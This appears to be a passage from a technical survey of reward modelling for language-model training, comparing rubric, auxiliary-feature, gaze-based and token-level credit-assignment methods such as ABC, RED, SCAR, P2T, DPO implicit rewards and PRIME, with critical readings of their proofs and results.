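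*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) gives each request its own checklist, rather than applying the same rules to every request of a given type. A language model writes the checklist with the help of a reference answer. The response can then be scored in two ways. In the explicit version, a judge marks each item, and a formula divides the total weight of the items met by the total weight of all items. If the items have weights of 5, 3 and 1 and the response meets the first and third, it scores 6/9, or 0.67. In the implicit version, the judge reads the whole checklist and gives the response one overall score.

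On medical questions, training with checklists beat training on a judge's direct rating. The implicit version, in which a judge uses the whole checklist to give one score, did best. The judge can account for items that overlap or for a failure that makes the rest irrelevant, which isn't possible when item scores are simply added up. The explicit version, which does add them up, is easier to audit because a developer can see which items lowered the score. In both versions, an error that no item mentions may not lower the score.

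### Features computed from the text

Oprea and Bâra gave reward models four extra inputs: the length of the response, a toxicity score from a separate classifier, an indicator of whether the response is a refusal, and the similarity in meaning between request and response. In simplified form:

score = text score + weighted features + interactions between text and features

The interactions let a feature's effect on the score depend on context. For example, a refusal can be right for a dangerous request but wrong for a harmless one.

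Adding auxiliary features to the response score raised pairwise accuracy on Anthropic's comparisons by 7 to 11 points for all ten language models tested. The best model improved from 72% to 83%. For that model, adding one feature at a time gave 74% with refusals, 75% with length, 77% with similarity and 78% with toxicity.

Some of this is new information, because the toxicity classifier learned from labels that were not in the reward model's training data. The gain from length is harder to explain. Preferred responses were on average only 16 characters longer than rejected ones, and the reward model already processes the whole response, so it has some information about length. The interactions may explain the gain if length matters for only some requests. Oprea and Bâra did not train a policy, so their results don't show whether the features would improve one. Rewarding length is risky in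 any case, because length is the easiest of the four features to inflate.

How long people look at each word might reveal what matters to them in an answer. *Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024) added predicted viewing times to reward models. Instead of recording new eye movements, the study used a separate model, trained on earlier recordings of people reading, to predict how long a reader would look at each token. A small network converted these predictions into the reward model's internal format, and the reward model then learned from ordinary comparisons of whole responses.

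With the best settings, adding predicted gaze raised accuracy on one set of comparisons from about 66% to between 70% and 72%. On another, HelpSteer2, one model improved from 53.3% to 62.4%. Those starting points are low, since guessing gives 50%. On RewardBench, the text-only models scored between 41% and 51% and the gaze models about 60% at best, while ArmoRM scored 89.0. A component that helps such weak models might add nothing to a good one. Because the gaze is predicted from the same text that the reward model reads, it gives the model no new facts about the response. The gains could also come from the extra trainable layers rather than from knowledge about human reading, since the baseline had neither.

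*Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, November 2026) is a follow-up by a different team from the one behind *Pointwise or Pairwise*. It spreads each predicted reading time over neighbouring tokens, because readers take in some text on either side of the word they are looking at. Average accuracy rose from 69.2% to 74.8% for one model, but the older method's results had a standard deviation of 4.9 points across six runs. Spreading the times equally far in both directions did almost as well, at 74.2%, although human readers see much further to the right. The study has no text-only baseline, so it shows that smoother gaze features beat spiky ones but leaves open whether either is needed.

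Real gaze recordings would add new information about the annotator. *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (2026) tracked people's eyes while they compared images and found that their gaze carried information about both their choice and their confidence in it. A developer could use that confidence to give doubtful labels less weight, but every annotation session would need eye-tracking equipment.

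### Preferences among correct answers

A verifier gives the same reward to every correct solution, including clumsy or repetitive ones. In *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (October 2026), Gwak and Ritter tested whether an auxiliary score that ranks equally correct solutions helps a model learn. They used two scores, both computed from the model's own probabilities. Self-certainty is higher when the model was confident of its tokens. UID-Conj is higher when the model's uncertainty varies widely across the solution but changes smoothly from one part to the next.

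In the main reinforcement-learning experiment, a model with 1.7 billion parameters was trained on 30 competition problems without the answers. The most common answer among its attempts was treated as correct. Attempts that agreed with it received a reward of 1, and the others received −1. The auxiliary score raised or lowered the reward of the agreeing attempts by at most 0.05.

Gwak and Ritter trained the model on solutions with verified answers in two other ways. The first, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains a policy on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. Here the pairs consisted of the correct solutions with the highest and lowest auxiliary scores. The second, weighted imitation, trained the model to copy all the correct solutions, with more weight on those with higher scores. The table shows the gains from UID-Conj, averaged over four sets of mathematics and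 science questions.

| Training method | Compared with | Gain in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | No auxiliary score | 1.22 | −0.25 to 2.85 |
| Reinforcement learning | Random auxiliary score | 1.23 | −0.06 to 2.54 |
| DPO | Random pairs of correct solutions | 1.25 | −0.90 to 3.47 |
| Weighted imitation | Equal weights | 1.93 | 0.44 to 3.44 |

Only the result for weighted imitation is clearly different from zero. The paper's abstract reports a gain of 2.08 points for reinforcement learning, the difference between the plain averages, but the paired analysis in the table estimates the gain at 1.22. With a larger, 4-billion-parameter model, UID-Conj did no better on average than training without an auxiliary score, and self-certainty did worse.

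The limit of 0.05 is also less strict than it looks. If all eight attempts at a problem agree, each receives 1, so only the auxiliary adjustments differ. If half the adjustments are +0.02 and half are −0.02, their standard deviation is 0.02, and GRPO converts them into advantages of +1 and −1. Right and wrong answers in an evenly split group would get advantages of the same size. On problems that the model finds easy, a component with a tiny weight can therefore determine the advantages by itself. Gwak and Ritter acknowledge that their reinforcement-learning experiments do not fully separate the value of the auxiliary score from the effect of having any reward differences to learn from in such groups.

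They also asked a language model to judge the reasoning in correct solutions. It preferred solutions chosen by self-certainty to random ones, with 13.2 percentage points more wins than losses for the smaller model, but it preferred random ones to those chosen by UID-Conj by 7.7 points. Yet UID-Conj gave better results than self-certainty in both DPO and weighted imitation. A model does not necessarily learn most from the solutions a judge prefers, so developers have to train a policy with an auxiliary score to find out whether it is worth adding.

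## Experiments that derive token scores from an already trained model

A model trained only on judgements of whole responses contains more information than the single number it outputs. Researchers have turned its attention weights, scores for unfinished text, gradients and token probabilities into rewards for individual tokens, without collecting new labels. Training with these rewards is usually faster and produces responses that the reward model scores higher. Quality as judged by another model improves less consistently. Splitting the score equally over all tokens sometimes works nearly as well, so part of the benefit comes from spreading the reward out.

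### Attention weights

In each layer of a language model, attention weights determine how much the model draws on every earlier token when it processes the current one. A reward model computes its score at the last token, so the last layer's weights give some indication of which tokens influenced the score. Chan and colleagues divide the score in proportion to these weights, a method they call attention-based credit (ABC):

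reward(t) = β × a(t) × score + (1 − β) × [score, if t is the last token]

Here a(t) is the attention on token t, averaged over the layer's parallel sets of weights and rescaled so that the shares in a response add up to 1. β sets how much of the score the method spreads across the tokens. If the four words of the Canberra answer have shares of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7 and β is 1, the score of 1.2 becomes 0.12, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.84. The reward model already computes the attention weights, so the method needs almost no extra computation. The reward model and the policy must divide text into tokens in the same way.

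Chan and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, a 6-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts and a 7-billion-parameter model to answer requests. On the reviews, ABC reached ordinary PPO's best reward in less than half as many steps. On the requests, an AI judge preferred the ABC model's answers 69.3% of the time.

The difference was clearest for long responses. When the reviews had to be 140 to 160 tokens long, some runs with a terminal reward collapsed, while ABC stayed stable. Splitting the score equally among tokens was also stable, although an equal split contains no information about which tokens matter. PPO's λ parameter is a likely explanation. With λ = 0.95 and a value model that has learned nothing yet, a token 100 places from the end receives only 0.6% of a terminal reward. Splitting the score puts some reward close to every token.

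Attention weights are never negative, so every token's reward has the same sign as the whole score. If a good answer contains one false sentence and the reward model attends to that sentence most, its tokens receive the largest rewards.

### What keeping the total guarantees

Chan and colleagues argue that ABC leaves the best policy unchanged because it is a form of potential-based shaping. They define a prefix's potential as the score of the finished response multiplied by the attention on the tokens so far. But the shaping theorem requires the potential to depend only on the current state, which here is the prefix. After "The capital is", the policy may write "Canberra" and score 1.2 or "Sydney" and score 0.2, so the same prefix can have different potentials.

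The proof works for a policy that always picks its most likely next token, because the prefix then determines the rest of the response. For policies that sample their tokens, as in PPO, Chan and colleagues suggest taking expectations, but their algorithm gives each token a share of the score that the sampled response received.

Their conclusion still holds, for a different reason. In the experiments, each response's token rewards add up to its original score, so the old and new problems are return-equivalent and have the same best policy.

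This does not guarantee that PPO will find that policy. PPO credits a token only with the rewards from that token onwards, on the assumption that the token cannot affect earlier rewards. Under ABC it can, because the rewards of earlier tokens depend on how the response ends. Suppose β is 1 and the reward model attends mainly to the opening words when the answer is right and to the last word when it is wrong.

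| Response | Score | Attention on the last word | Reward for the first three words | Reward for the last word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital is Canberra | 1.2 | 10% | 1.08 | 0.12 |
| The capital is Sydney | 0.2 | 90% | 0.02 | 0.18 |

Both rows add up to the correct score, but at the last word "Sydney" receives more than "Canberra", so PPO makes the wrong answer more likely. The 1.08 goes to words that both responses share. Such an extreme case may be rare, and keeping part of the terminal reward protects against it. With β at 0.8, "Canberra" receives 0.34 and "Sydney" 0.18.

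### Differences between prefix scores

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, avoid this problem by using the reward model's scores for the unfinished response. Each token earns the change it makes to the prefix score:

reward(t) = score of the text up to and including t − score of the text before t

Suppose the request alone scores 0, and the scores after the three tokens of a response are 0.4, 0.1 and 1.0.

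| Token | Prefix score before | Prefix score after | Token reward | Reward still to come, including this token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

In every row, the reward still to come equals the final score of 1.0 minus the prefix score before the token. The prefix score therefore acts as a baseline and leaves the average policy gradient unchanged, even if it is wrong. It does affect the noise in the gradient, which falls if the prefix score is good and rises if it is bad. An ordinary reward model was never trained to score unfinished text, so its prefix scores may be little better than guesses.

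RED's token rewards add up to the final score minus the score of the request alone, and the request's score is the same for every response to it. RED is therefore a form of potential-based shaping, where the potential is the prefix score for unfinished responses and zero for finished ones.

Li and colleagues also prove that this shaping leaves every advantage unchanged when the value model is exact, because such a model predicts the reward still to come and so cancels the redistribution. Any gain must therefore come from the value model being imperfect, as it is in practice, especially early in training. Algorithms that give every token the response's total, such as GRPO in its usual form, also gain nothing, because subtracting the group's average removes the constant for the request.

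A reward model already processes every token of a response to compute the final score. RED's only change is to apply the model's scoring layer at each token instead of once, so it needs no extra training and very little extra computation.

Li and colleagues trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters to answer questions and summarise Reddit posts. RED produced a higher average reward-model score than ordinary PPO in all six combinations of model and task. GPT-4 also compared each trained model with the same model before reinforcement learning. The table shows the trained model's percentage of wins minus its percentage of losses.

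| Task | Model | PPO | PPO with ABC | PPO with RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | LLaMA | 2.0 | −3.0 | 39.0 |
| Questions | LLaMA 3 | 12.5 | −24.5 | 13.0 |
| Questions | Qwen2.5 | 6.5 | not tested | 5.0 |
| Summaries | LLaMA | 15.0 | 21.5 | 33.0 |
| Summaries | LLaMA 3 | 59.5 | 57.0 | 57.0 |
| Summaries | Qwen2.5 | 31.0 | not tested | 44.0 |

The gains are large for LLaMA, the oldest model, but of the two newer models, only Qwen2.5 shows a sizeable gain, and only on summaries. The percentages are multiples of half a point, which suggests that each is based on about 200 comparisons. With so few comparisons, even Qwen2.5's 13-point gain could be due to chance. ABC did worse than ordinary PPO in three of four cases, in contrast to Chan and colleagues' own results.

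In another test, Li and colleagues added random noise to the token rewards and adjusted the last token's reward to keep the total unchanged. RED still beat a terminal reward, even when the noise was as large as the natural spread of rewards within a response. This is partly because RED acts as a baseline, so noise unrelated to the policy's choices cancels out on average, although a systematic error in the final score would not.

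Better credit assignment can also push a model further toward the wrong objective. In an experiment with separate models that score helpfulness and harm, RED combined with RLOO, an algorithm similar to GRPO, raised LLaMA's helpfulness score from 1.33 to 2.27 but reduced the share of safe responses from 44.2% to 37.0%. With PPO, that share stayed level or rose.

### Shapley values over phrases and sentences

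Prefix differences credit tokens in order of appearance, so if two phrases raise the score only when both are present, the second gets all the credit. Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing a shared payoff, instead average each part's contribution over all possible orders. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies this method by treating the parts of a response as players in a cooperative game. The payoff for any subset of parts is the reward model's score for the response with the other parts blanked out.

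Suppose a response has two phrases. The first scores 0.2 alone, the second scores 0.6 alone, and both together score 1.0. The first phrase contributes 0.2 if it is added first and 0.4 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.3. The second contributes 0.6 or 0.8, so its Shapley value is 0.7. The two values add up to the full score of 1.0. Prefix differences would give 0.2 and 0.8. SCAR assigns each phrase's Shapley value as a reward at the phrase's last token.

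Cao and colleagues set the payoff for an empty response to zero, although a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. Unlike ABC, SCAR can give harmful phrases a negative reward, but the reward is negative only relative to that zero point.

Exact Shapley values for a response with N parts require 2^N scores, which is more than a million for 20 parts. Cao and colleagues reduce this to roughly N² with Owen values, an approximation that treats related parts as blocks. They also group tokens into grammatical phrases, or into sentences when responses are long. For a summarisation model with a billion parameters, 1,000 training steps took 48 GPU hours with token-level values and 7 with phrase-level values. The two versions reached similar rewards, but each was run only once.

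SCAR and ABC were both tested against a terminal reward and an equal split, on similar tasks. The numbers below are reward-model scores, so only those within a row are comparable.

| Study and measure | Task | Terminal reward | Equal split | ABC or SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC, average during training | Film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| ABC, average during training | Summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
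| ABC, average during training | Requests | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |
| SCAR, after training | Film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| SCAR, after training | Summaries | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| SCAR, after training | Requests | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

On requests, an equal split accounted for most of ABC's gain, but in the SCAR experiments it did worse than a terminal reward. On film reviews, the pattern was reversed. An equal split is therefore unreliable as a method, though it is still essential to include as a comparison.

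Other judges' preferences only partly matched SCAR's higher reward scores. SCAR's summaries scored far higher than those from training with a terminal reward, but Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred them only 61.2% of the time. When the task was to respond to requests, GPT-4 Turbo preferred SCAR's answers to those from terminal-reward training 56.3% of the time, and preferred them to ABC's answers 54.9% of the time.

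The proof that SCAR preserves the best policy shows only that the totals stay equal, although Cao and colleagues present it as an application of potential-based shaping. A phrase's Shapley value depends on later phrases, so the warning about rewards already given also applies to SCAR. The method also assumes that the reward model can sensibly score text with gaps in it.

### Gradients

A more direct way to measure a token's influence is to replace it with an empty token and see how much the score changes. This normally takes one run of the reward model per token. Wu, Tan and colleagues, in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, a 2026 conference paper, estimate all the changes at once:

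influence(t) ≈ gradient of the score at t · (embedding of t − embedding of the empty token)

An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model, and the gradient measures how the score would respond to small changes in that list. One forward pass and one backward pass are enough to estimate the influence of every token, however long the response. The estimates are approximate because replacing a whole word is not a small change.

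The method, which they call process-to-token (P2T) attribution, turns the influences into rewards as follows:

reward(t) = score + 0.6 × score × share(t)

The shares are all positive and add up to 1, and tokens with more influence get larger shares. By the paper's own formula, the token rewards add up to the score times (the number of tokens + 0.6), not exactly to the original score as the paper says. For 100 tokens and a score of 1, the total is 100.6, of which attribution distributes only 0.6. The method therefore adds reward instead of redistributing it, so the guarantees that depend on equal totals do not apply. If the score were negative, the tokens that had raised it would receive the largest penalties, so the formula suits only scores that are never negative.

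In the reported experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with GRPO averaged 45.6% on five mathematics tests with outcome rewards alone and 51.9% with P2T added. But P2T started from a process reward model, which had already learned to judge reasoning steps. That model accounted for almost half the gain in an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method at a time. Accuracy in the ablation was 48.0% with outcome rewards, 50.6% with process rewards added and 53.8% with P2T.

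The results also depended on the choice of empty token. A padding token gave 53.8%, but an end-of-text token gave 50.3%, which would remove the benefit of attribution. The version that needs a single backward pass reached 52.6%, while the best result came from a more accurate estimate that combines gradients at several points between the empty token and the real one.

### Reading the same response under two prompts

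A model can also score tokens by comparing how likely they are under two prompts. *T-REG* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the frozen reference model one prompt to write a better version of a response and another to write a worse version. Tokens that are more likely under the first prompt get a higher score. The method limits scores to between −0.5 and 0.5 and needs two passes over each response, but no separate reward model.

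The policy learns from preferences between whole responses, and the token scores only guide how it spreads each preference over tokens, which limits the damage from a wrong score. T-REG improved on its baselines by up to 3.8% on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.4% on Arena-Hard, two tests of general assistance.

The policy can find the tokens relevant to a reward more precisely when its prompt includes the information behind the check that produced the reward. For each reward, the MRTPO algorithm in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* runs the policy on the same response with two different prompts and compares the results. One prompt contains the information behind all the checks, such as the required format, a database error message and the correct query, and the other omits the information for that reward's check.

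1. At each position, it measures how far apart the model's two predictions for the next token are. It uses the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for completely different ones.
2. It converts the distance into a weight: 0.5 + 0.5 × distance at this token / average distance in the response.
3. It multiplies that reward's advantage by the weight and adds up the results for all the rewards.

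A token with three times the average distance gets a weight of 2, and one with a distance of zero gets 0.5. The weights average 1, so the response's average advantage is the same as under GDPO, which gives every token the same sum of normalised rewards.

The distances largely fall where they should. When the request asked for a particular closing phrase, that phrase accounted for about 40% of the distance but only 4% of the tokens. When a required element was missing, the distance shifted to where the element should have been.

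A control experiment shows that these positions matter. On database queries, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy averaged 71.6% with GDPO and 73.2% with MRTPO. Shuffling the MRTPO weights among the tokens of each response reduced accuracy to 71.0%. This is better evidence for accurate credit than a comparison with a terminal reward, because the shuffled version used the same weights and only their positions changed. Using one shared set of weights for all the rewards gave 72.6%, so giving each reward its own weights also helped.

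With only two rewards, as in tool calling, MRTPO ended close to GDPO but learned faster. After ten steps it followed the required format in 97% of cases, compared with 2% for GDPO. The extra readings made each training step 10% to 20% slower. The method needs information that can be written into a prompt, so it cannot identify which tokens contributed to a reward for something like response length.

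### Token rewards implied by DPO

DPO does without a separate reward model, but the policy it trains still contains a reward for every token. The derivation has five steps.

1. RLHF seeks the policy with the highest average score after subtracting β times its distance from the reference model.
2. The ideal policy gives each response the probability π*(response) = π_ref(response) × exp(score/β) / Z. The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1 and depends only on the request.
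3. Solving for the score gives β × ln[π*(response) / π_ref(response)] + β × ln Z.
4. The Bradley-Terry formula uses the difference between two scores for the same request, so Z cancels. DPO can therefore train the policy directly on pairs of responses.
5. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the score splits into one term per token:

implicit token reward(t) = β × ln[π_DPO(t) / π_ref(t)]

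Suppose the reference model answers "Canberra" and "Sydney" equally often, the two answers score 1.2 and 0.2, and β is 1. The ideal policy then writes "Canberra" 73% of the time. "Canberra" gets a reward of ln(0.73/0.5) = 0.38, and "Sydney" gets ln(0.27/0.5) = −0.62. The rewards differ by 1, as the scores do. "The capital is" gets a reward of 0, because the ideal policy writes these words as often as the reference model does.

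In this ideal case, an implicit reward is also the difference between the values of two prefixes. The prefix "The capital is" has a value of 0.82, a kind of average that gives more weight to high scores, and adding "Canberra" raises the value to 1.2. The formula therefore rewards a token according to how much it changes the expected outcome, as it should under the theory of redistribution.

Li and colleagues argue in an appendix that DPO can implicitly represent any way of splitting a response's score among its tokens, because its loss contains only totals. But the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 1, so only one split is possible once the totals for every possible response are fixed. Real training data cover a tiny fraction of possible responses, so the split that a trained model learns may still be wrong.

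*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) applies the same derivation to agents. It adds up the log-ratios of each action and uses the previous version of the policy as the reference model.

### Training with implicit rewards

*DPO Meets PPO* (2024) introduced reinforced token optimisation (RTO), which first trains a DPO model and then uses its token rewards in PPO. Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, give the formula:

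reward(t) = β₁ × ln[π_DPO(t) / π_ref(t)] − β₂ × ln[π(t) / π_ref(t)] + β₃ × [score of the response, if t is the last token]

The first term is the implicit reward, the second is the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model, and the third comes from an ordinary reward model. If β₁ and β₂ were equal and β₃ were zero, the best policy would be the DPO model itself. To go beyond that model, RTO has to weight the implicit reward more heavily than the penalty or include the ordinary score. RTO adds the implicit reward to the ordinary score, so the total reward changes.

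Jin and colleagues compared RTO with other methods on three programming tests, using a model with 8 billion parameters.

| Training method | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of example answers only | 84.8% | 69.4% | 40.5% |
| DPO | 78.1% | 70.6% | 24.1% |
| PPO | 84.2% | 68.6% | 37.8% |
| RTO | 87.8% | 60.6% | 37.8% |

RTO scored highest on HumanEval but eight points below PPO on MBPP. Plain imitation beat RTO on two of the three tests. In the same study's mathematics experiments, a full training run took 10 hours with RTO, about 7 with PPO and just over 2 with DPO. These results do not show a general advantage for RTO that would justify the extra time.

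Preference pairs are also unnecessary when a program can mark answers right or wrong. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) defines the score of a response as β times its log-ratio, then trains the model to give correct responses high scores and incorrect ones low scores. As Chen, Wang and Yan (2026), in *Extreme Region Policy Distillation*, write it, with a minus sign added so that training minimises it, the loss is:

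loss = −ln σ(score) for a correct response, and −ln(1 − σ(score)) for an incorrect one

The step's reward is the sum of the log-ratios over the step. This implicit process reward model learns only from final answers. On the MATH problems, such models beat the baselines and took fewer resources to develop. Adding responses per problem helped more than adding problems, and the problems had to resemble the intended task. Adding step labels from Math-Shepherd did not improve the models further. Math-Shepherd infers its labels from sampled continuations, so this result is weak evidence of what careful human labels might add.

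PRIME (process reinforcement through implicit rewards) updates such a model during training. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how PRIME combines implicit and outcome rewards.

1. The policy writes a group of responses, and a program marks each final answer right or wrong.
2. The implicit reward model learns from these marks.
3. The algorithm computes a reward for every token from the log-ratio between that model and the reference model.
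4. It adds up the token rewards still to come and combines them with the outcome reward. It also subtracts a baseline taken from the other responses in the group.

This needs no step labels, but it requires training another language model alongside the policy. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* points out that PRIME works only with right-or-wrong outcomes.

Wu, Tan and colleagues compared PRIME with P2T and SPRO. SPRO computes log-ratios from the policy itself, so it needs no additional reward model. All the methods started from the same 7-billion-parameter model. The figures below are averages over four mathematics tests and two programming tests.

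| Reward | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 36.1% | 28.4% |
| PRIME | 41.0% | 26.2% |
| SPRO | 42.2% | 30.8% |
| P2T | 44.0% | 34.1% |

PRIME raised mathematics scores by almost five points but slightly lowered programming scores. SPRO scored higher on both without training another model. Comparing PRIME with P2T is less fair, because P2T's scorer, unlike PRIME's, was trained on judgements of steps.

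Chen and colleagues first train a copy of the policy for dozens of steps on a fixed batch of responses, which often improves the copy but moves it far from the original. They then use the log-ratio between the copy and the original policy as a token reward for training the original, while limiting how far it can move. On mathematics, the resulting policy matched or beat the copy while staying much closer to the original. The token rewards can therefore preserve the useful part of a policy change and leave out some of the rest.

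### Objections to implicit rewards

A token's implicit reward measures how much training changed its probability, and the largest changes may be in formatting. Suppose annotators prefer answers with lists, and DPO raises the probability of a line break after the first sentence from 0.1 to 0.4. With β at 1, the line break's reward is ln 4 = 1.39, more than three times the reward for the correct answer, "Canberra". A policy trained on these rewards could learn to add line breaks before it learns facts.

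Part of this may be accurate credit. A line break can commit a response to a list, and if annotators prefer lists, that token did make the response more likely to be preferred. The fault then lies in the preferences, and any accurate way of dividing the score among tokens would reproduce it. But a DPO model may also reward line breaks where no list follows. The terminal score in RTO gives some protection, because it comes from an ordinary reward model, which can still give a badly formatted response a low score.

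*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compares implicit reward models with ordinary ones that have a scoring layer. The two can share the same language model, training data and loss, and differ only in how they compute the score, but the implicit models tend to generalise worse, especially to unfamiliar data. The paper attributes this to a heavier reliance on superficial token-level cues, an explanation supported by its theory and experiments. The experiments also provide evidence against other explanations.

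The formula makes this plausible. An ordinary reward model scores a response from its internal representation, which may be similar for two sentences with the same meaning, whereas an implicit model adds up the probabilities of particular words. Training an implicit model to favour "The capital is Canberra" may therefore raise its score for "Australia is governed from Canberra" by less.

Some training methods reduce the need for a reward model to generalise. PRIME keeps training its reward model on the policy's latest responses, so the model mostly scores text similar to its recent training data. Implicit process reward models also did best on problems close to their training data, which is consistent with limited generalisation. Neither fact shows that the token scores are right. A DPO model that stays fixed while the policy changes may have to generalise more, because the policy may move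 towards wording that the DPO model was never trained to judge.

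## Experiments that train a model to score parts of a response from whole-response labels

An ordinary reward model learns to score only finished responses, so its scores for unfinished text can be little better than guesses. Researchers can instead train a model to score tokens, segments or sentences while annotators still judge only whole responses. The best such model identifies the preferred response nearly as often from the first half of each response as from the full text. Policies trained on these finer scores have mostly outperformed policies trained on one score per response. However, unequal training settings may explain part of the largest gain, and one method made PPO more efficient without improving the answers.

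### From token scores to one number

Annotators judge whole responses, so a model that scores tokens needs a rule for combining those scores into one that can be trained on the labels. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning*, gave every token a score between 0 and 1 and trained the model so that the combined scores ranked responses as the labels did. When there are two responses and the token scores are summed, the loss is the Bradley-Terry loss applied to those sums. With more than two responses, the loss uses the whole ranking at once.

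Summing token scores creates a length bias. If every score is positive, a long response can get a higher total just because it has more tokens. Ten mediocre tokens at 0.5 add up to 5.0, while four good ones at 0.9 add up to 3.6. If annotators prefer the short response, the model has to lower the ten tokens' average score below 0.36 to fit the label, and the token scores then reflect length as well as quality.

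Yang and colleagues considered three alternatives: the average, a soft maximum and a soft minimum. Leaving out a scale factor common to the compared responses, the last two are:

soft maximum = β × ln(sum of exp(score / β) over all tokens)

soft minimum = −β × ln(sum of exp(−score / β) over all tokens)

Here β is a temperature. When it is small, the soft maximum is close to the highest token score and the soft minimum is close to the lowest.

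| Rule | Ten tokens at 0.5 | Four tokens at 0.9 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 5.0 | 3.6 | Long response |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.9 | Short response |
| Soft maximum, β = 0.1 | 0.73 | 1.04 | Short response |
| Soft maximum, β = 1 | 2.80 | 2.29 | Long response |
| Soft minimum, β = 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.76 | Short response |

The right rule for combining scores depends on the task. A maximum makes sense in one application, writing short prompts that steer a language model to classify text, because a single key token may help more than several mediocre ones. The soft maximum still favours length at high temperatures, because T equal scores give a result β × ln T above their shared value, where β is the temperature. The average has the opposite weakness, because adding a correct but unremarkable sentence lowers it.

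When no example answers were available, Yang and colleagues trained the policy to raise each token's own score and ignored the scores of later tokens. This removes the noise from later tokens, but the policy isn't penalised for a high-scoring token that leads to a bad ending unless the token's score already reflects that ending. They also retrained the scoring model on the policy's latest text, because a model fitted to early, poor responses may score later ones inaccurately. Retraining only in the first half of training reduced computation by 25–30% with little loss of quality. The method was competitive on prompt writing and summarisation, both small tasks by current standards.

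### Segments and sentences

When the same group scaled the idea up to PPO and larger models, they found single tokens too fine a unit. In a 2025 follow-up, Yin, Yang and colleagues instead gave one reward to each semantically complete segment of text. Yang and colleagues also updated their own paper to compare token-level rewards with one reward per response for policies trained with PPO, using GPT-4o as the judge.

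| Starting model | Test | One reward per response | Token-level rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Instruct, 8 billion | AlpacaEval 2 | 40.8 | 45.8 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct, 8 billion | Arena-Hard | 36.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct, 8 billion | MT-Bench | 7.76 | 7.93 |
| Llama 3, imitation training only, 8 billion | AlpacaEval 2 | 21.2 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3, imitation training only, 8 billion | Arena-Hard | 18.7 | 26.0 |
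| Llama 3, imitation training only, 8 billion | MT-Bench | 7.11 | 7.13 |

Token-level rewards did better in every row, with the largest gain on Arena-Hard. The update has no separate figures for segments, so these results support finer rewards in general but not segments in particular. The gains are smaller on AlpacaEval 2, where the figures are corrected for answer length, so longer answers may account for part of the gain on Arena-Hard.

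Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, scored each sentence of a response, because people often judge an essay piece by piece and single tokens have little meaning on their own. They split the text with a trained segmentation model, since cutting at full stops fails on decimals and program code, and added rules for splitting very long sentences. Each sentence's score is the change it makes to the prefix score, as in RED, and the response's score is a weighted sum of the sentence scores.

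If every sentence had the same weight, training would produce an ordinary reward model. Suppose the prefix score is 0 for the request alone and 0.6, 0.2 and 1.0 after the three sentences of a response, so the changes are 0.6, −0.4 and 0.8. With equal weights, the intermediate scores cancel and only the final 1.0 affects the response's score. Qiu and colleagues therefore let the model learn the weights through an attention mechanism, which gives more weight to a sentence if the text up to that point resembles the whole response in meaning. With weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the sentences contribute 0.12, −0.12 and 0.40, and the response scores 0.40.

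With unequal weights, the loss depends on the intermediate scores, but this doesn't make those scores accurate. In this example, raising the score after the second sentence from 0.2 to 0.3 lowers the response's total by 0.02, because the second sentence then adds 0.1 more and the third adds 0.1 less, and the third has the larger weight. The weights also depend on how the response ends, so a sentence's reward can change after the policy has written it. The training algorithm can therefore credit the wrong part of a response, as it can with ABC.

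Despite this, the sentence-level model beat a whole-response model by 2.7% on RewardBench, and policies trained with it beat all the baselines on AlpacaEval. One baseline used the differences in an ordinary reward model's scores between sentence boundaries. It also gave one reward per sentence, so more frequent rewards alone can't explain the improvement over it.

### Q-RM: logits as action values

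The action value of a token is the expected total reward if a policy chooses that token and then continues as well as possible. If a model estimated this value directly, the training algorithm would not need to add up later rewards. In *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) train such a model from preferences between whole responses. They call it the Q-function reward model (Q-RM), because Q is the usual symbol for an action value.

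Q-RM is built like a language model but never generates text. For every possible next token, it computes a logit, the raw number that a language model turns into a probability. DPO models also yield token rewards, but they use the same probabilities to generate text and to score it, so a fluent wrong token may get a good score. In an example from GSM8K, a DPO model gave large rewards to line breaks but not to the amounts of money that determined the answer. Q-RM separates scoring from generation and needs no reference model.

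Its training objective resembles the average rule, with a margin added:

predicted probability that A wins = σ(β × [mean logit of A's tokens − mean logit of B's tokens] − γ)

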